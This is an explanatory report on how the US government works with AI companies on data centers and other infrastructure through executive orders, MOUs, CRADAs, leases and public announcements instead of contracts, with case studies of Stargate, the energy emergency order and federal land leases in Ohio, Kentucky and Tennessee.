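# How the US government coordinates with AI companies on infrastructure without formal contracts

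## Federal contracts and what the government uses in their place

The United States government buys from artificial intelligence (AI) companies under contracts governed by a large body of federal law. It also coordinates with them without buying anything, as when the president presents a company's investment plan at the White House, the president issues an executive order directing agencies to offer land or data, or a company signs a pledge. In 2025 and 2026, much of the joint activity on AI infrastructure (data centers, chips, supercomputers, electricity and scientific data) involved no purchase, and neither did government testing of new AI models.

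In an informal arrangement, the government and a company coordinate on the basis of an announcement, order, memorandum or pledge, without an enforceable agreement. Defenders say such arrangements are quick to make, flexible enough for a fast-moving field, and use private capital instead of taxpayer money. Critics worry about an accountability gap, in which no court, auditor, legislator or member of the public can check a decision or transfer of value. How far either side is right in a given case depends a good deal on the legal form the parties chose, and some forms fall between a formal contract and no contract at all.

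### What a procurement contract brings with it

An agency must use a procurement contract when the main purpose of an agreement is to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use, according to the U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021). Acquiring includes purchase, lease and barter, so an exchange without money can still require a contract. The director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, may exempt a transaction or program.

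The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchases, and the statutes behind it attach several protections to federal contracts. A contracting officer, who holds written authority to commit the agency, normally signs only when an appropriation (a law by which Congress provides money for a stated purpose) covers the cost. The agency must usually open the purchase to competition and justify in writing any decision to deal with only one company. The contract sets out what the company will deliver and the price, or a method for calculating it. Many contracts allow federal auditors to examine the company's records, though the audit terms are much lighter for purchases of ordinary commercial products.

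A company that loses the competition can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. GAO has 100 days to decide, and a prompt protest normally pauses the work until then. If the winner fails to deliver, the government can end the contract and charge the winner the extra cost of buying elsewhere. If the government fails to pay, the company can sue. The government can also end a contract for its own convenience, a right rare in private business, and pay only for the work done so far and the costs of stopping.

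### From grants to announcements

Like contracts, grants and cooperative agreements bind both sides and transfer money. But an agency uses them to support an activity that a law has authorized, such as research or factory construction, rather than to acquire something for its own use. The agency expects to take a substantial part in the work under a cooperative agreement, but not under a grant.

An other transaction agreement is a binding agreement that Congress has exempted from most purchasing and grant rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* explains that officials can add, change or leave out clauses that an ordinary contract would carry. The Department of Energy, which is involved in many AI arrangements because it owns the 17 national laboratories, has a similar power for research, development and demonstration projects.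 In its guide, the Department of Energy (2023) presented the power as a way to work with companies that do not otherwise take its money. The EFI Foundation's *The Untapped Benefits of DOE's Other Transaction Authority* (2026) lists grants, prizes, cooperative agreements and contracts as the department's usual tools and argues for using other transaction agreements as well.

The exemption has conditions. Under the U.S. Code, the department must determine in writing that a standard contract, grant or cooperative agreement is not feasible or appropriate, and the power lapses on September 30, 2030. The Department of Energy (2025) added detail in an interim rule:

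- A Senate-confirmed official must approve each use of the power.
- The company should bear at least half the cost where practicable, and may take no profit on the research itself.
- In-kind contributions (computing time, software, equipment or staff that a company gives in place of money) can count toward the company's share, but only if its records bear them out.
- The department must hold a competition wherever feasible, and an official who skips it must record the reason.

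A senior procurement official can approve departures from most of the rule's terms, though not from the approval requirement.

In a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a federal laboratory and a company share research work. The laboratory may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but the U.S. Code bars it from giving the company federal funds. The company may pay the laboratory. The company also receives an option on an exclusive license, within an agreed field, to inventions that laboratory employees make under the agreement, while the government keeps a license for its own use. Contractors run most of the national laboratories and must submit a proposed CRADA to the department overseeing the laboratory. The department has 30 days to approve it, reject it or ask for changes, but can waive this review. A laboratory director must give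 special consideration to small firms and preference to firms that will manufacture in the United States, but the statute does not generally require a competition.

A lease also binds both sides, but the company normally pays the government. The Department of Energy may lease out land that it does not currently need at a site it is closing or reconfiguring. The lease can run for up to ten years, or longer if it includes a renewal option that the department finds to be in the public interest. The department may charge less than market value and accept payment in kind, such as guarding and maintaining the property. It cannot keep any of the money unless Congress authorizes it to in an appropriations act. Leases of other federal land are governed by other statutes.

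A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a signed statement of intended cooperation. It normally binds neither side and commits no money, and its drafters usually say so in the text. A court could still find a contract if officials with the right authority exchanged definite promises with a company in a document titled "memorandum".

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to the government that carries no legal penalty if the company breaks it. The pressure to keep it comes from the company's concern for its reputation and its wish to stay on good terms with officials who regulate it or may buy from it. An announcement may not include even a signed promise. A dollar figure in a White House announcement can be a firm plan, an upper limit, or spending the company had already scheduled, and readers can't tell which from the announcement alone.

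| Form | Who has binding duties | Can federal money go to the company? | Can the public normally read the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | Both sides | Yes | Award amounts appear online; the text usually only on request, with deletions |
| Grant or cooperative agreement | Both sides | Yes | Much as for contracts |
| Other transaction agreement | Both sides | Yes | Seldom in full |
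| CRADA | Both sides | No, but the company may pay the laboratory | Seldom in full |
| Lease of federal land | Both sides | Normally no; the company pays rent | Varies; often only on request |
| MOU | Normally neither | No | Only if a party releases it or someone requests it |
| Voluntary commitment | Neither | No | Usually, since companies make these promises in public |
| Announcement | Neither | No | Yes, though there may be no agreement behind it |

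### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. Executive orders are not in the table because they are not agreements. A company has not promised anything just because an order mentions it or its industry.

The president can issue an order directing how agencies use the powers and funds they already have. The order can set deadlines and priorities, tell agencies to offer land for lease or negotiate with companies, and change how agencies buy. The president cannot create a power that neither the Constitution nor a statute provides. The Supreme Court struck down President Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills for that reason in 1952.

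An order cannot supply new money either. Under the Constitution, money leaves the Treasury only through an appropriation. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff, 2020) concludes from Supreme Court cases that officials may not use their other powers to compel a payment without one. Orders therefore tend to include the phrase "subject to the availability of appropriations". Most also end with a clause denying outsiders any right to enforce them in court. The government publishes nearly all of them in the Federal Register, its daily journal, and a later president can revoke any of them.

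### The spending laws that apply without a contract

Officials who avoid a contract still have to obey the general laws on public money. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2017) is the standard guide to those laws.

The most basic rule is that an agency may spend an appropriation only on the purposes for which Congress made it. Congress cannot list every expense, so GAO allows those that serve the purpose without being named in the law. *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations* (Riccard and Fiorentino, 2023) sets out GAO's three tests. The expense must contribute directly to the appropriation's purpose or to an authorized function of the agency, no law may prohibit it, and no other appropriation may already provide for it. The rule applies to informal arrangements because they are rarely free for the government. Appropriations pay for staff hours, electricity and time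 on a federal supercomputer.

Agencies have room to move money around. Congress usually provides it in lump sums called accounts, each covering several programs. Reprogramming shifts money between purposes within one account, such as from fusion research to computing where a single science account funds both. An agency may generally do this unless a statute restricts it, although many appropriations acts require agencies to notify the appropriations committees before making larger shifts or starting a new program. A transfer moves money from one account to another, such as from nuclear cleanup to science, and is unlawful unless a statute specifically allows it. A president who wants a new AI program without waiting for Congress will therefore look first to reprogramming.

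The Antideficiency Act bars federal officials from spending more than the amount available or committing the government to pay before Congress has provided the money, according to the summary in *Antideficiency Act Background*. It also bars them from accepting voluntary services, except in emergencies that threaten life or property. Agencies must report violations to Congress and the president, and a knowing and willful violation is a crime.

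The ban on voluntary services is meant to prevent volunteers from billing the government later, so an agency may accept free services if the provider agrees in writing, before starting, that it expects no payment and gives up any future claim. GAO's *Department of the Treasury--Acceptance of Voluntary Services* (2014) applied the writing requirement to four unpaid people who had worked in the Treasury's international office for between four and fourteen months, three of them writing daily briefings on European financial markets. The Treasury argued that all four had given "binding oral waivers", but GAO rejected the argument and found a violation.

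The Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires an official who receives money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury, normally within three days, and the agency cannot spend it without an appropriation. Congress passed the first version in 1849, when customs agents were covering expenses out of the duties they collected. Stiff notes that about 15 percent of the duties never reached the Treasury in 1845. Without such a rule, an agency could fund itself from outside sources, which lawyers call augmenting an appropriation, and escape Congress's control.

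An agency can break the rule without handling any money. In 2004 the Department of Energy transferred clean uranium to a company, the United States Enrichment Corporation, which sold it and put the proceeds toward decontamination work that the department was responsible for funding. GAO concluded in 2006 that the department had circumvented the act by using the company as its sales agent. Yet GAO has also allowed the Federal Communications Commission to accept free exhibition space at an industry trade show, reasoning that the commission had received no funds and that the organizers benefited from its presence. The two decisions leave considerable room for argument over in-kind contributions. It is fairly safe legally for a company to give an agency something useful, but not to pay a bill the agency already owes or sell public property on its behalf.

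### The disclosure laws

Two statutes give the public a view of dealings between agencies and companies, and each has gaps that matter for informal arrangements.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that include people from outside the government and that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice. Such a committee needs a charter and a fairly balanced membership, and it must announce its meetings in advance, hold most of them in public and make its papers available. The act does not apply when an official meets one chief executive or hears several executives each give their own opinion. It also generally does not cover groups whose job is to carry out a project instead of advising on one.

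Under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, anyone may ask a federal agency for its records. The agency can withhold material under nine exemptions, one of which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The act does not cover a company's own files, or those of the president and the president's closest White House advisers. A requester can therefore ask the Department of Energy for a memorandum of understanding, but may have no way to obtain a company's understanding with White House staff if no agency holds a record of it.

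Congress has further protected some binding agreements from disclosure, so they can be less public than unenforceable pledges. In both CRADAs and the Department of Energy's other transactions, commercially sensitive information from the joint work can stay confidential for up to five years, or up to 30 if the agency finds that the technology needs that long to reach the market. Companies that apply for an other transaction can also keep their proposals and business plans confidential for five years.

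### An example: $10 million of free computing

Suppose an AI company offers a national laboratory free computing time that it would normally sell for $10 million. Suppose also that the Department of Energy either handles the offer itself or approves what the laboratory signs.

If the department wants the computing for its own use and treats the deal as a purchase, it needs a procurement contract. At the normal price, it would need $10 million from an appropriation that covers this kind of research, and it would usually have to invite competing offers. A contract can also have a price of zero. GAO's *General Services Administration* (2003) approved a plan under which real estate brokers would find office space for the government at no charge and collect commissions from landlords. This was a contract because the brokers gave their services and the government gave them the right to represent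 it. In a 1928 case that GAO still cites, a firm gave the Federal Trade Commission free transcripts of its hearings in return for the exclusive right to sell copies to the public.

An AI company might likewise want something back, such as access to scientific data, and a no-cost contract would put that exchange in writing. GAO pointed to a possible conflict in the brokers' deal between the government's interest in value and the brokers' interest in high commissions. A company that supplies free computing in the hope of later sales has a comparable interest. It is also unsettled how far an agency can use such a contract to get something it could not lawfully buy. *No-Cost Contracts Frequently Asked Questions* (2008) found no GAO decision on the point and advised agencies to remember that they receive a service under such a contract, even though they pay nothing for it.

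A gift raises other problems, which depend on what the company gives. Graduate School USA's *How to Analyze Miscellaneous Receipts and Gifts in Federal Appropriations* explains that the United States can accept gifts without special permission, but an agency needs statutory authority to keep one for its own use. A check for $10 million therefore has to go to the Treasury unless a statute provides otherwise. The Department of Energy has authority to keep gifts of property that help its work, which would easily cover donated servers. Time on machines that the company still owns looks more like a service, so the department should get the written waiver that the Treasury lacked. If the company only wants to demonstrate its product, a 1905 decision by the Comptroller of the Treasury may help. The Comptroller let a vendor install an appliance on Navy property for a free trial because the vendor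 was serving its own interests, but required the vendor to remove it at its own expense if the Navy did not buy it.

A CRADA would suit the offer best if the company and the laboratory had a research project in common. The CRADA statute lets the laboratory accept the computing, and even keep and spend a cash contribution. In exchange, the laboratory could offer its scientists' time and its facilities, but no funds. The agreement would have to specify the research and fit the laboratory's mission. A CRADA would be the wrong form if the laboratory simply wanted more computing for its general work, because the statute's definition of a CRADA excludes procurement contracts.

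Under an MOU, the two sides could announce the $10 million the next day. The company would have no duty to deliver any computing, and the laboratory could not sue if it received only half. The parties would still need a CRADA, a no-cost contract, or at least a waiver of payment before any computing arrived. The department could not promise in the MOU to buy more computing next year, because it would be committing money that Congress had not yet provided. It also could not use the MOU to have the company pay a computing bill that the laboratory already owed to someone else, because that would raise the uranium problem again.

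### Five questions for each case

All four versions involve the same $10 million, and a press release could describe them all in the same words. Asking the same five questions about each real arrangement helps tell them apart.

1. **Who promised what?** The president's description of a company's plans is not the company's promise, and "up to $10 million" is a different promise from "$10 million".
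2. **In which document?** An order, an MOU and a CRADA can all belong to one initiative, with the public statements describing the whole and the legal duties sitting in only one of them.
3. **Can the public read it?** Publication of a summary or a list of signatories leaves the terms unknown.
4. **Who pays?** The answer has to include in-kind contributions on both sides, such as federal land, data and staff time, and has to identify the appropriation behind any federal share.
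5. **What follows if someone breaks the promise?** There may be a lawsuit, a repayment, the end of the arrangement, bad publicity or nothing at all. Whether courts and auditors can in practice step in is a separate matter from what the document provides.

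## Stargate: a private project announced at the White House

On January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office, President Trump and three executives announced Stargate, a new company that would build data centers for OpenAI in the United States. With him in the Roosevelt Room of the White House were Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; Larry Ellison of Oracle, a cloud computing company; and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. According to the transcript, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (Trump, 2025), Trump said Stargate would invest "$500 billion at least" and create over 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately".

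Son was more careful, saying the partners would immediately start deploying $100 billion, "with a goal of making $500 billion" within four years. In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), published by OpenAI the same day, OpenAI and SoftBank similarly described Stargate as a company that "intends to invest" $500 billion. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations.

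Son told the president that the partners had signed the day before, but the companies said in their statement that they were still finalizing "definitive agreements". Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025) reported that part of the first $100 billion would be debt from outside lenders, which SoftBank still had to raise.

### What each side promised

The companies made a public statement of intent, which is a voluntary commitment at most. The government gave them nothing in exchange, so it has nothing to reclaim if they invest less than $500 billion.

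Trump's commitments were vaguer than the companies'. "I'm going to help a lot through emergency declarations," he said, explaining that the data centers would need a lot of electricity, which the companies could generate on site. He also promised to make things "as easy as it can be". He offered no grant, loan, tax credit or purchase. GZERO Media's *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley* described Stargate as a privately funded joint venture.

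The online article *OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle unveil $500 billion Stargate project* called Stargate a venture "backed by the U.S. government". But the government had neither put up money nor guaranteed a debt, as a financial backer normally would. The mistake was easy to make because the president introduced the project himself and spoke of nearly $3 trillion in new investments that "we've already secured".

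The first site also predated the administration. Ellison said at the event that ten buildings were already going up in Texas. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI announces The Stargate Project* said the site was probably Oracle's existing project in Abilene, which Oracle was leasing from the developer Crusoe. Construction there began in the second quarter of 2024, months before the election, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a site-by-site survey by a private research institute. Son told Trump that "we wouldn't have decided unless you won". That cannot be true of Abilene, though it may be true of the later sites.

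### What an endorsement can be worth

A company can gain a good deal from a president's support without receiving any money. SoftBank had to raise tens of billions of dollars, and lenders to a construction project worry about delay. If they believe federal agencies will help, they may lend more or charge less. Publicity also helps. S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) suggests that OpenAI timed the announcement to take "full advantage of the current political publicity frenzy".

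Electricity was the most pressing need. In Northern Virginia, the wait to connect a data center to the grid had grown from two years to as much as seven, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Stargate's developers planned to avoid the wait by building their own power plants, and Trump publicly approved of the plan. Officials deciding on permits for such plants know what the president wants, as do members of his party who hear complaints from voters about a data center.

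The president gets credit for jobs and investment at almost no cost to the budget, which is a large part of the case for arrangements like this one. The endorsement's effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the companies would have built without it. The endorsement has less influence on state and local governments, which control much of the permitting for data centers and their power plants.

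### The energy emergency order

Trump had declared the emergency the day before the event, in Executive Order 14156. The order's text (Federal Register, 2025) does not mention AI, data centers or Stargate. The closest passage is about the energy needed "to power the next generation of technology".

In the order, Trump instructed agencies to use their existing authorities, emergency powers included, to speed up the production, transport and generation of energy. He pointed them to several in particular:

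- the Army Corps of Engineers' emergency procedures for permits under the Clean Water Act;
- faster consultations under the Endangered Species Act;
- a power to carry out military construction during a national emergency.

The order includes the usual clauses on appropriations and enforcement, so OpenAI could not have sued to get the help Trump offered. Its definition of energy covers gas, coal, uranium, geothermal heat and hydropower but leaves out wind and solar. This omission matters for Stargate's site in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where the developer plans to get 70 percent of the power from wind, solar and batteries.

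Most emergency powers have their own legal tests, according to an early analysis on a Columbia Law School blog. Under the Army Corps' guidance, an emergency must involve an unacceptable hazard to life, a significant loss of property, or immediate and unforeseen economic hardship. A federal appeals court has held that a similar power over gas pipelines covers breakdowns and sudden demand, but not a foreseeable rise in demand. A data center takes years to plan, so its energy needs would seem too foreseeable to qualify.

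The analysis found only two relevant powers for which a declared emergency might be enough. One let agencies make alternative arrangements for environmental review. The other concerned loan guarantees under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president support industries essential to national defense.

A group of states sued in May 2025, arguing that agencies were using the order to cut short environmental and historic preservation reviews. The government asked the court to dismiss the case in March 2026. *Energy Emergency Executive Order*, the Oregon Department of Justice's page on the lawsuit, lists that request as pending in its latest entry. Trump meanwhile extended the emergency for a year in a Federal Register notice (2026), again without mentioning AI.

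Little of this can be tied to Stargate. At least three of its sites will run on gas plants built beside them. The order may have eased a federal permit for one of these plants, but Epoch AI's survey mentions no such case. The best-documented power permit came from the state of Texas, which in November 2026 allowed 620 gas engines, with a capacity of about 2.6 gigawatts, at the Stargate campus in Shackelford County, as Thomas (2026) reported in the Cleanview newsletter. Texas had just ended a two-month pause on permits for gas plants at data centers, which the federal emergency had not prevented. The state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on pausing all data center permits until new safeguards were in place.

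### The dispute over a federal backstop

OpenAI wanted financial help from the government as well as emergency declarations. In March 2025 it wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in favor of tax credits, loans and other support for companies building AI infrastructure. It wrote again on October 27, asking the administration to work with Congress to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centers, makers of AI servers, and parts for the electrical grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). If all of Stargate's first $100 billion had qualified, the credit would have been worth $35 billion.

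The letters drew little public attention until November 5, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke at a Wall Street Journal event about how the company would pay for its chips. She hoped for an "ecosystem of banks, private equity, maybe even governmental" support, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government backstop*. Asked to explain, she spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She answered "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

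A federal backstop is a government promise to cover a lender's losses if the borrower cannot pay. It makes borrowing cheaper by moving the risk from the lender to the taxpayer. It may cost nothing if the borrower succeeds, whereas a tax credit costs the Treasury money either way. Federal agencies generally need Congress to authorize a loan guarantee and appropriate money for the expected losses.

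Friar retreated the same evening. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* quotes her post: "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments." She added that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, posted that there would be "no federal bailout of AI". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reports that unnamed officials said on November 7 that the administration had no plans for a backstop.

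Altman continued to defend the tax credit in a post quoted by LexisNexis, calling it "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI". The two are different, but both would use public money to lower the cost of data centers, which OpenAI's letter had asked the credit to cover.

In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Sacks and the science office's director, Michael Kratsios, what support they planned for AI companies. She also asked for the dates and participants of any meetings about a backstop, with answers due by December 1. Sacks had still not replied when Warren (2026) wrote to Altman on January 28. She pointed out that Altman had ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers but not guarantees for the whole AI industry, which would also benefit OpenAI. She put the company's spending commitments at about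 $1.4 trillion over eight years, against annualized revenue of $20 billion in 2025.

The White House's refusal was therefore as informal as its original offer of help. It consisted of a social media post and remarks by anonymous officials, neither of which would stop the administration from changing its mind.

In April 2026 the president authorized federal purchases and financial support for large-scale energy infrastructure in a memorandum to the energy secretary, *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (Federal Register, 2026). He relied on the emergency declared in Executive Order 14156 to waive the law's usual requirements. A power plant that serves a data center might qualify, though the memorandum does not name any company or project. According to ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks*,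 it was one of several such determinations, which included no funding amounts or timetable.

### Federal land and Japanese money in Ohio

The most substantial federal help for an OpenAI data center came at a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. In March 2026 the Department of Energy announced a "public-private partnership" with SoftBank and its subsidiary SB Energy to build a 10-gigawatt data center there. Three cabinet secretaries attended the announcement. The site was one of 16 that the department had offered to technology companies. CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants* reported that the project included $33.3 billion in Japanese funding for gas-fired power, under a trade and investment agreement Trump announced the year before.

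OpenAI signed a 20-year lease with SB Energy in August. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the campus would occupy both private land and land controlled by the Department of Energy, and thanked the administration for its leadership. The announcement did not use the name Stargate, although two of Stargate's founding partners are involved. Whether the campus counts toward Stargate's total therefore depends on how Stargate is defined.

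The government contributed land and the diplomacy behind the Japanese money. The guarantee came from Nvidia, which designs the chips the campus will use. According to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), Nvidia is backing the credit for the first 4.25 gigawatts and has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy finds no other tenant. If SB Energy had to sell the site, Nvidia could owe up to $105 billion. Defenders of informal arrangements can fairly cite this deal, because a private company with a stake in the outcome took on the kind of risk that Friar had suggested the government take.

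### Sites, spending and jobs in late 2026

The companies announced five more sites in September 2025 (Fortune, *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers*, 2025). By April 2026 Epoch AI counted seven sites under development: three in Texas and one each in New Mexico, Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio. The Ohio site in that count is in Lordstown, not Pike County. The seven sites would draw more than 9 gigawatts in total, close to New York City's peak demand.

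| | Announced in January 2025 | Latest public figures |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $100 billion "immediately"; $500 billion within four years | No official total |
| Jobs | Over 100,000 "almost immediately" (Trump); "hundreds of thousands" (the companies) | No official count; OpenAI forecasts 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 permanent ones in Pike County |
| Sites | Texas, with others under evaluation | Seven in April 2026, plus the Pike County lease in August |
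| Computing capacity | No figure | About 0.3 gigawatts operating in April 2026; first 0.8 gigawatts in Pike County due in 2028 |

Epoch AI judged that the companies still had time to finish by 2029, but warned that plans can change even after construction starts. OpenAI had already dropped an expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft took the adjacent site instead. Lordstown has banned future data centers. After several candidates who favored restrictions won in the November 2026 elections, OpenAI discussed lowering its expectations for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

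Spending is especially hard to measure because no single company's accounts would show it. When OpenAI and Oracle announced a later deal, the commentator M.G. Siegler remarked that the joint company seemed to exist only in name while OpenAI used "Stargate" as a brand. Different developers are building the sites, and either Oracle or SoftBank will own the computers inside. As a rough comparison, Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* put data center construction under way in Texas by all developers at $89.5 billion.

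No federal agency appears to publish figures on Stargate's investment or hiring, and the January 2025 announcement did not require the companies to report any. Under the energy emergency order, agencies must send the White House regular status reports, but these cover permits and consultations. The most detailed public tracking comes from Epoch AI, which relies on satellite images, company announcements and regulatory filings. Its estimates are uncertain. It first put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 gigawatts, then halved that figure within a week. OpenAI has promised a yearly public report on hiring, community investment, water and energy use, but only for the campus in Pike County.

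## Federal land and faster permits for AI data centers

The Ohio campus that OpenAI is leasing lies partly on Department of Energy land, and the department has been trying to bring AI data centers to several more of its nuclear sites. These sites suit developers because many already have heavy power lines, water supplies and large empty tracts. In 2025, two presidents, about six months apart, ordered agencies to offer federal land for data centers, and they set very different requirements for the companies that would use it.

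### What each president asked of developers

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. In *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), he told the Departments of Defense and Energy each to look for at least three sites that companies could lease for data centers capable of training the most advanced models. The departments had until June 30 to hold a public competition and name any winners. As far as their legal authority and the public interest allowed, they also had to write demanding terms into the leases:

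- The company would line up enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour. Wind, solar and nuclear power counted, as did gas plants that captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide.
- It would pay all the costs, including environmental reviews, transmission lines, eventual decommissioning and the fair market value of the land.
- It would follow security standards for its equipment and its model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves), and report on its investors.
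- It would sign an MOU with the government's AI Safety Institute on testing its models for national security risks.
- It would offer the government its models for national security work on terms no worse than market rates.
- It would buy an appropriate share of its advanced chips from American factories, or work toward doing so, and plan to offer spare computing to small firms.

Labor standards were a factor in choosing the winning applicants but were not a term of the leases. The departments would consider whether an applicant planned to pay prevailing wages, hire apprentices and promote good relations with workers, for instance through a project labor agreement, which settles terms with unions before construction starts.

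The term on model testing gave the MOU, a normally non-binding document, some force, because a company that refused to sign it could have lost its chance at the land.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, in Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order has no lease terms and no conditions on clean power, wages, model testing or rent. A project qualifies for help if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, if it protects national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. The order's list of power equipment includes gas turbines and coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment, but not wind or solar.

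Trump also added financial support, telling the Commerce Department to start an initiative that could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. He extended faster permitting to qualifying projects on private land, whereas Biden's permitting measures had centered on federal sites.

The Department of Energy can still negotiate rent, security or clean power into individual leases. But it no longer has a presidential instruction to do so, and the public has no list of terms to check the leases against. One argument for the change is that Biden's terms might have left few bidders. He wanted the data centers running at full capacity by the end of 2027, which left very little time to build a clean power supply that matches demand every hour.

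### Leasing powers

Trump's order could draw only on leasing powers that Congress had already granted, and the Department of Energy has relied on two of them. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, it cited the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and the Department of Energy (2025) told bidders that the lease would cover only the use of the land. At Paducah, Kentucky, it cited the Hall Amendment, which allows rent below market value.

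Before signing a lease under the Hall Amendment, the department must ask the Environmental Protection Agency, or a state official at some sites, to agree that the lease is consistent with public health and safety. It can go ahead if it gets no answer within 60 days. Under a related law on former nuclear weapons facilities, the department must also notify the congressional defense committees and wait 30 days. Neither step requires it to show the lease to the public.

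Military land has stricter rules on price, since the statute for leasing it generally requires at least fair market value, in cash or in kind. Trump told the Defense Department to identify suitable sites on its bases and lease them competitively under that statute. He did not mention competition when he instructed the Departments of Energy and the Interior to consult industry and then take the Commerce Department's advice on which companies should get their sites. The Department of Energy invited competing proposals anyway.

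### Environmental reviews and the permitting dashboard

Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency must study the environmental effects of a major federal action before taking it. A categorical exclusion lets the agency skip the study for a type of action that normally has no significant effect. Trump gave agencies ten days to identify existing exclusions that could help data centers and told them to work on new ones. He also told them to presume that they lack substantial control over a project when federal financial assistance covers less than half its cost, which would exempt the assistance from review.

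The Department of Energy applied an exclusion to the land it plans to lease for the Paducah data center. Its notice, *CX-270971* (Department of Energy, 2026), is dated May 4, almost three months before the department announced the project. It describes a plan to lease about 785 acres but names neither a tenant nor a data center. On the accompanying form, *Lease of Real Property (Leasing Parcel B)* (Department of Energy, 2026), officials confirmed that there was no "segmentation", which means dividing a large project into pieces that look harmless individually.

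An opponent could dispute that answer by pointing to the lease's purpose, a campus that will use as much electricity as a big city. Signing a lease disturbs no soil, though, and the department could reply that later permits will bring their own reviews. For a separate, smaller lease of 100 acres at Paducah, the department used an exclusion for property transfers, according to its *Lease of Real Property (Leasing Parcel A)* (Department of Energy, 2026). Recent law would also support the department, because the Supreme Court told judges in May 2025 to defer to agencies on how broad an environmental review must be.

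The federal permitting dashboard is a public website that lists large projects, the permits they need and the target date for each. It comes from a 2015 transportation law known as FAST-41. Under Trump's order, an agency can refer a data center to the council that runs the dashboard. The council's director then has 30 days to designate it a "transparency project" and may publish its schedule. Some projects can later become "covered projects". For those, agencies have to coordinate their reviews on a common timetable, and opponents generally have two years to sue over a permit instead of six.

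The public dashboard covers permits, but not rent or other lease terms. It also does not speed up state permits unless the state chooses to take part. Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development*, an early law firm analysis, cautioned that many of the order's measures would require changes to existing regulations, which is a slow process and likely to provoke lawsuits.

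### From a request for information to a lease

The Department of Energy started looking for sites before Trump issued his order. In April 2025 it published a list of 16 possible sites with a request for information, a way to ask companies for their views without offering them anything. On July 24, the day after the order, it narrowed the list to four, according to Bisnow's *Energy Department Identifies Federal Land For Data Centers, Power Plants*. It then asked companies for proposals at each site.

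| Site | Land offered | Developer chosen | Planned capacity | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | 44,000 to 100,000 acres, depending on the account | None known | None announced | Department planned to choose by December 2025 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Two parcels, of 95 and 150 acres | None | None | Department turned down all proposals (August 2026) |
| Paducah, Kentucky | About 785 acres | Brookfield, with NextEra Energy for power | 1.8-gigawatt data center; 2 gigawatts of gas power; 2.6 gigawatts of batteries | Lease not yet complete (August 2026) |
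| Savannah River, South Carolina | No acreage in the selection announcement | Amentum | 1-gigawatt data center; about 2 gigawatts of power | Lease under negotiation (July 2026) |

On September 8, 2025, the Department of Energy asked for applications for its land in Idaho. It planned to make selections by December 19, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), which put the available land at nearly 44,000 acres. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* put it at up to 100,000 acres. No selection appears to have followed.

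**Oak Ridge.** Companies submitted proposals for private data centers at Oak Ridge by the December 1, 2025 deadline. In August 2026, Energy Department spokesman Ben Williams said the department was turning them down for now to concentrate on Ohio and Kentucky, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. Williams did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge in the future. The decision did not cover the supercomputers that the government hosts there.

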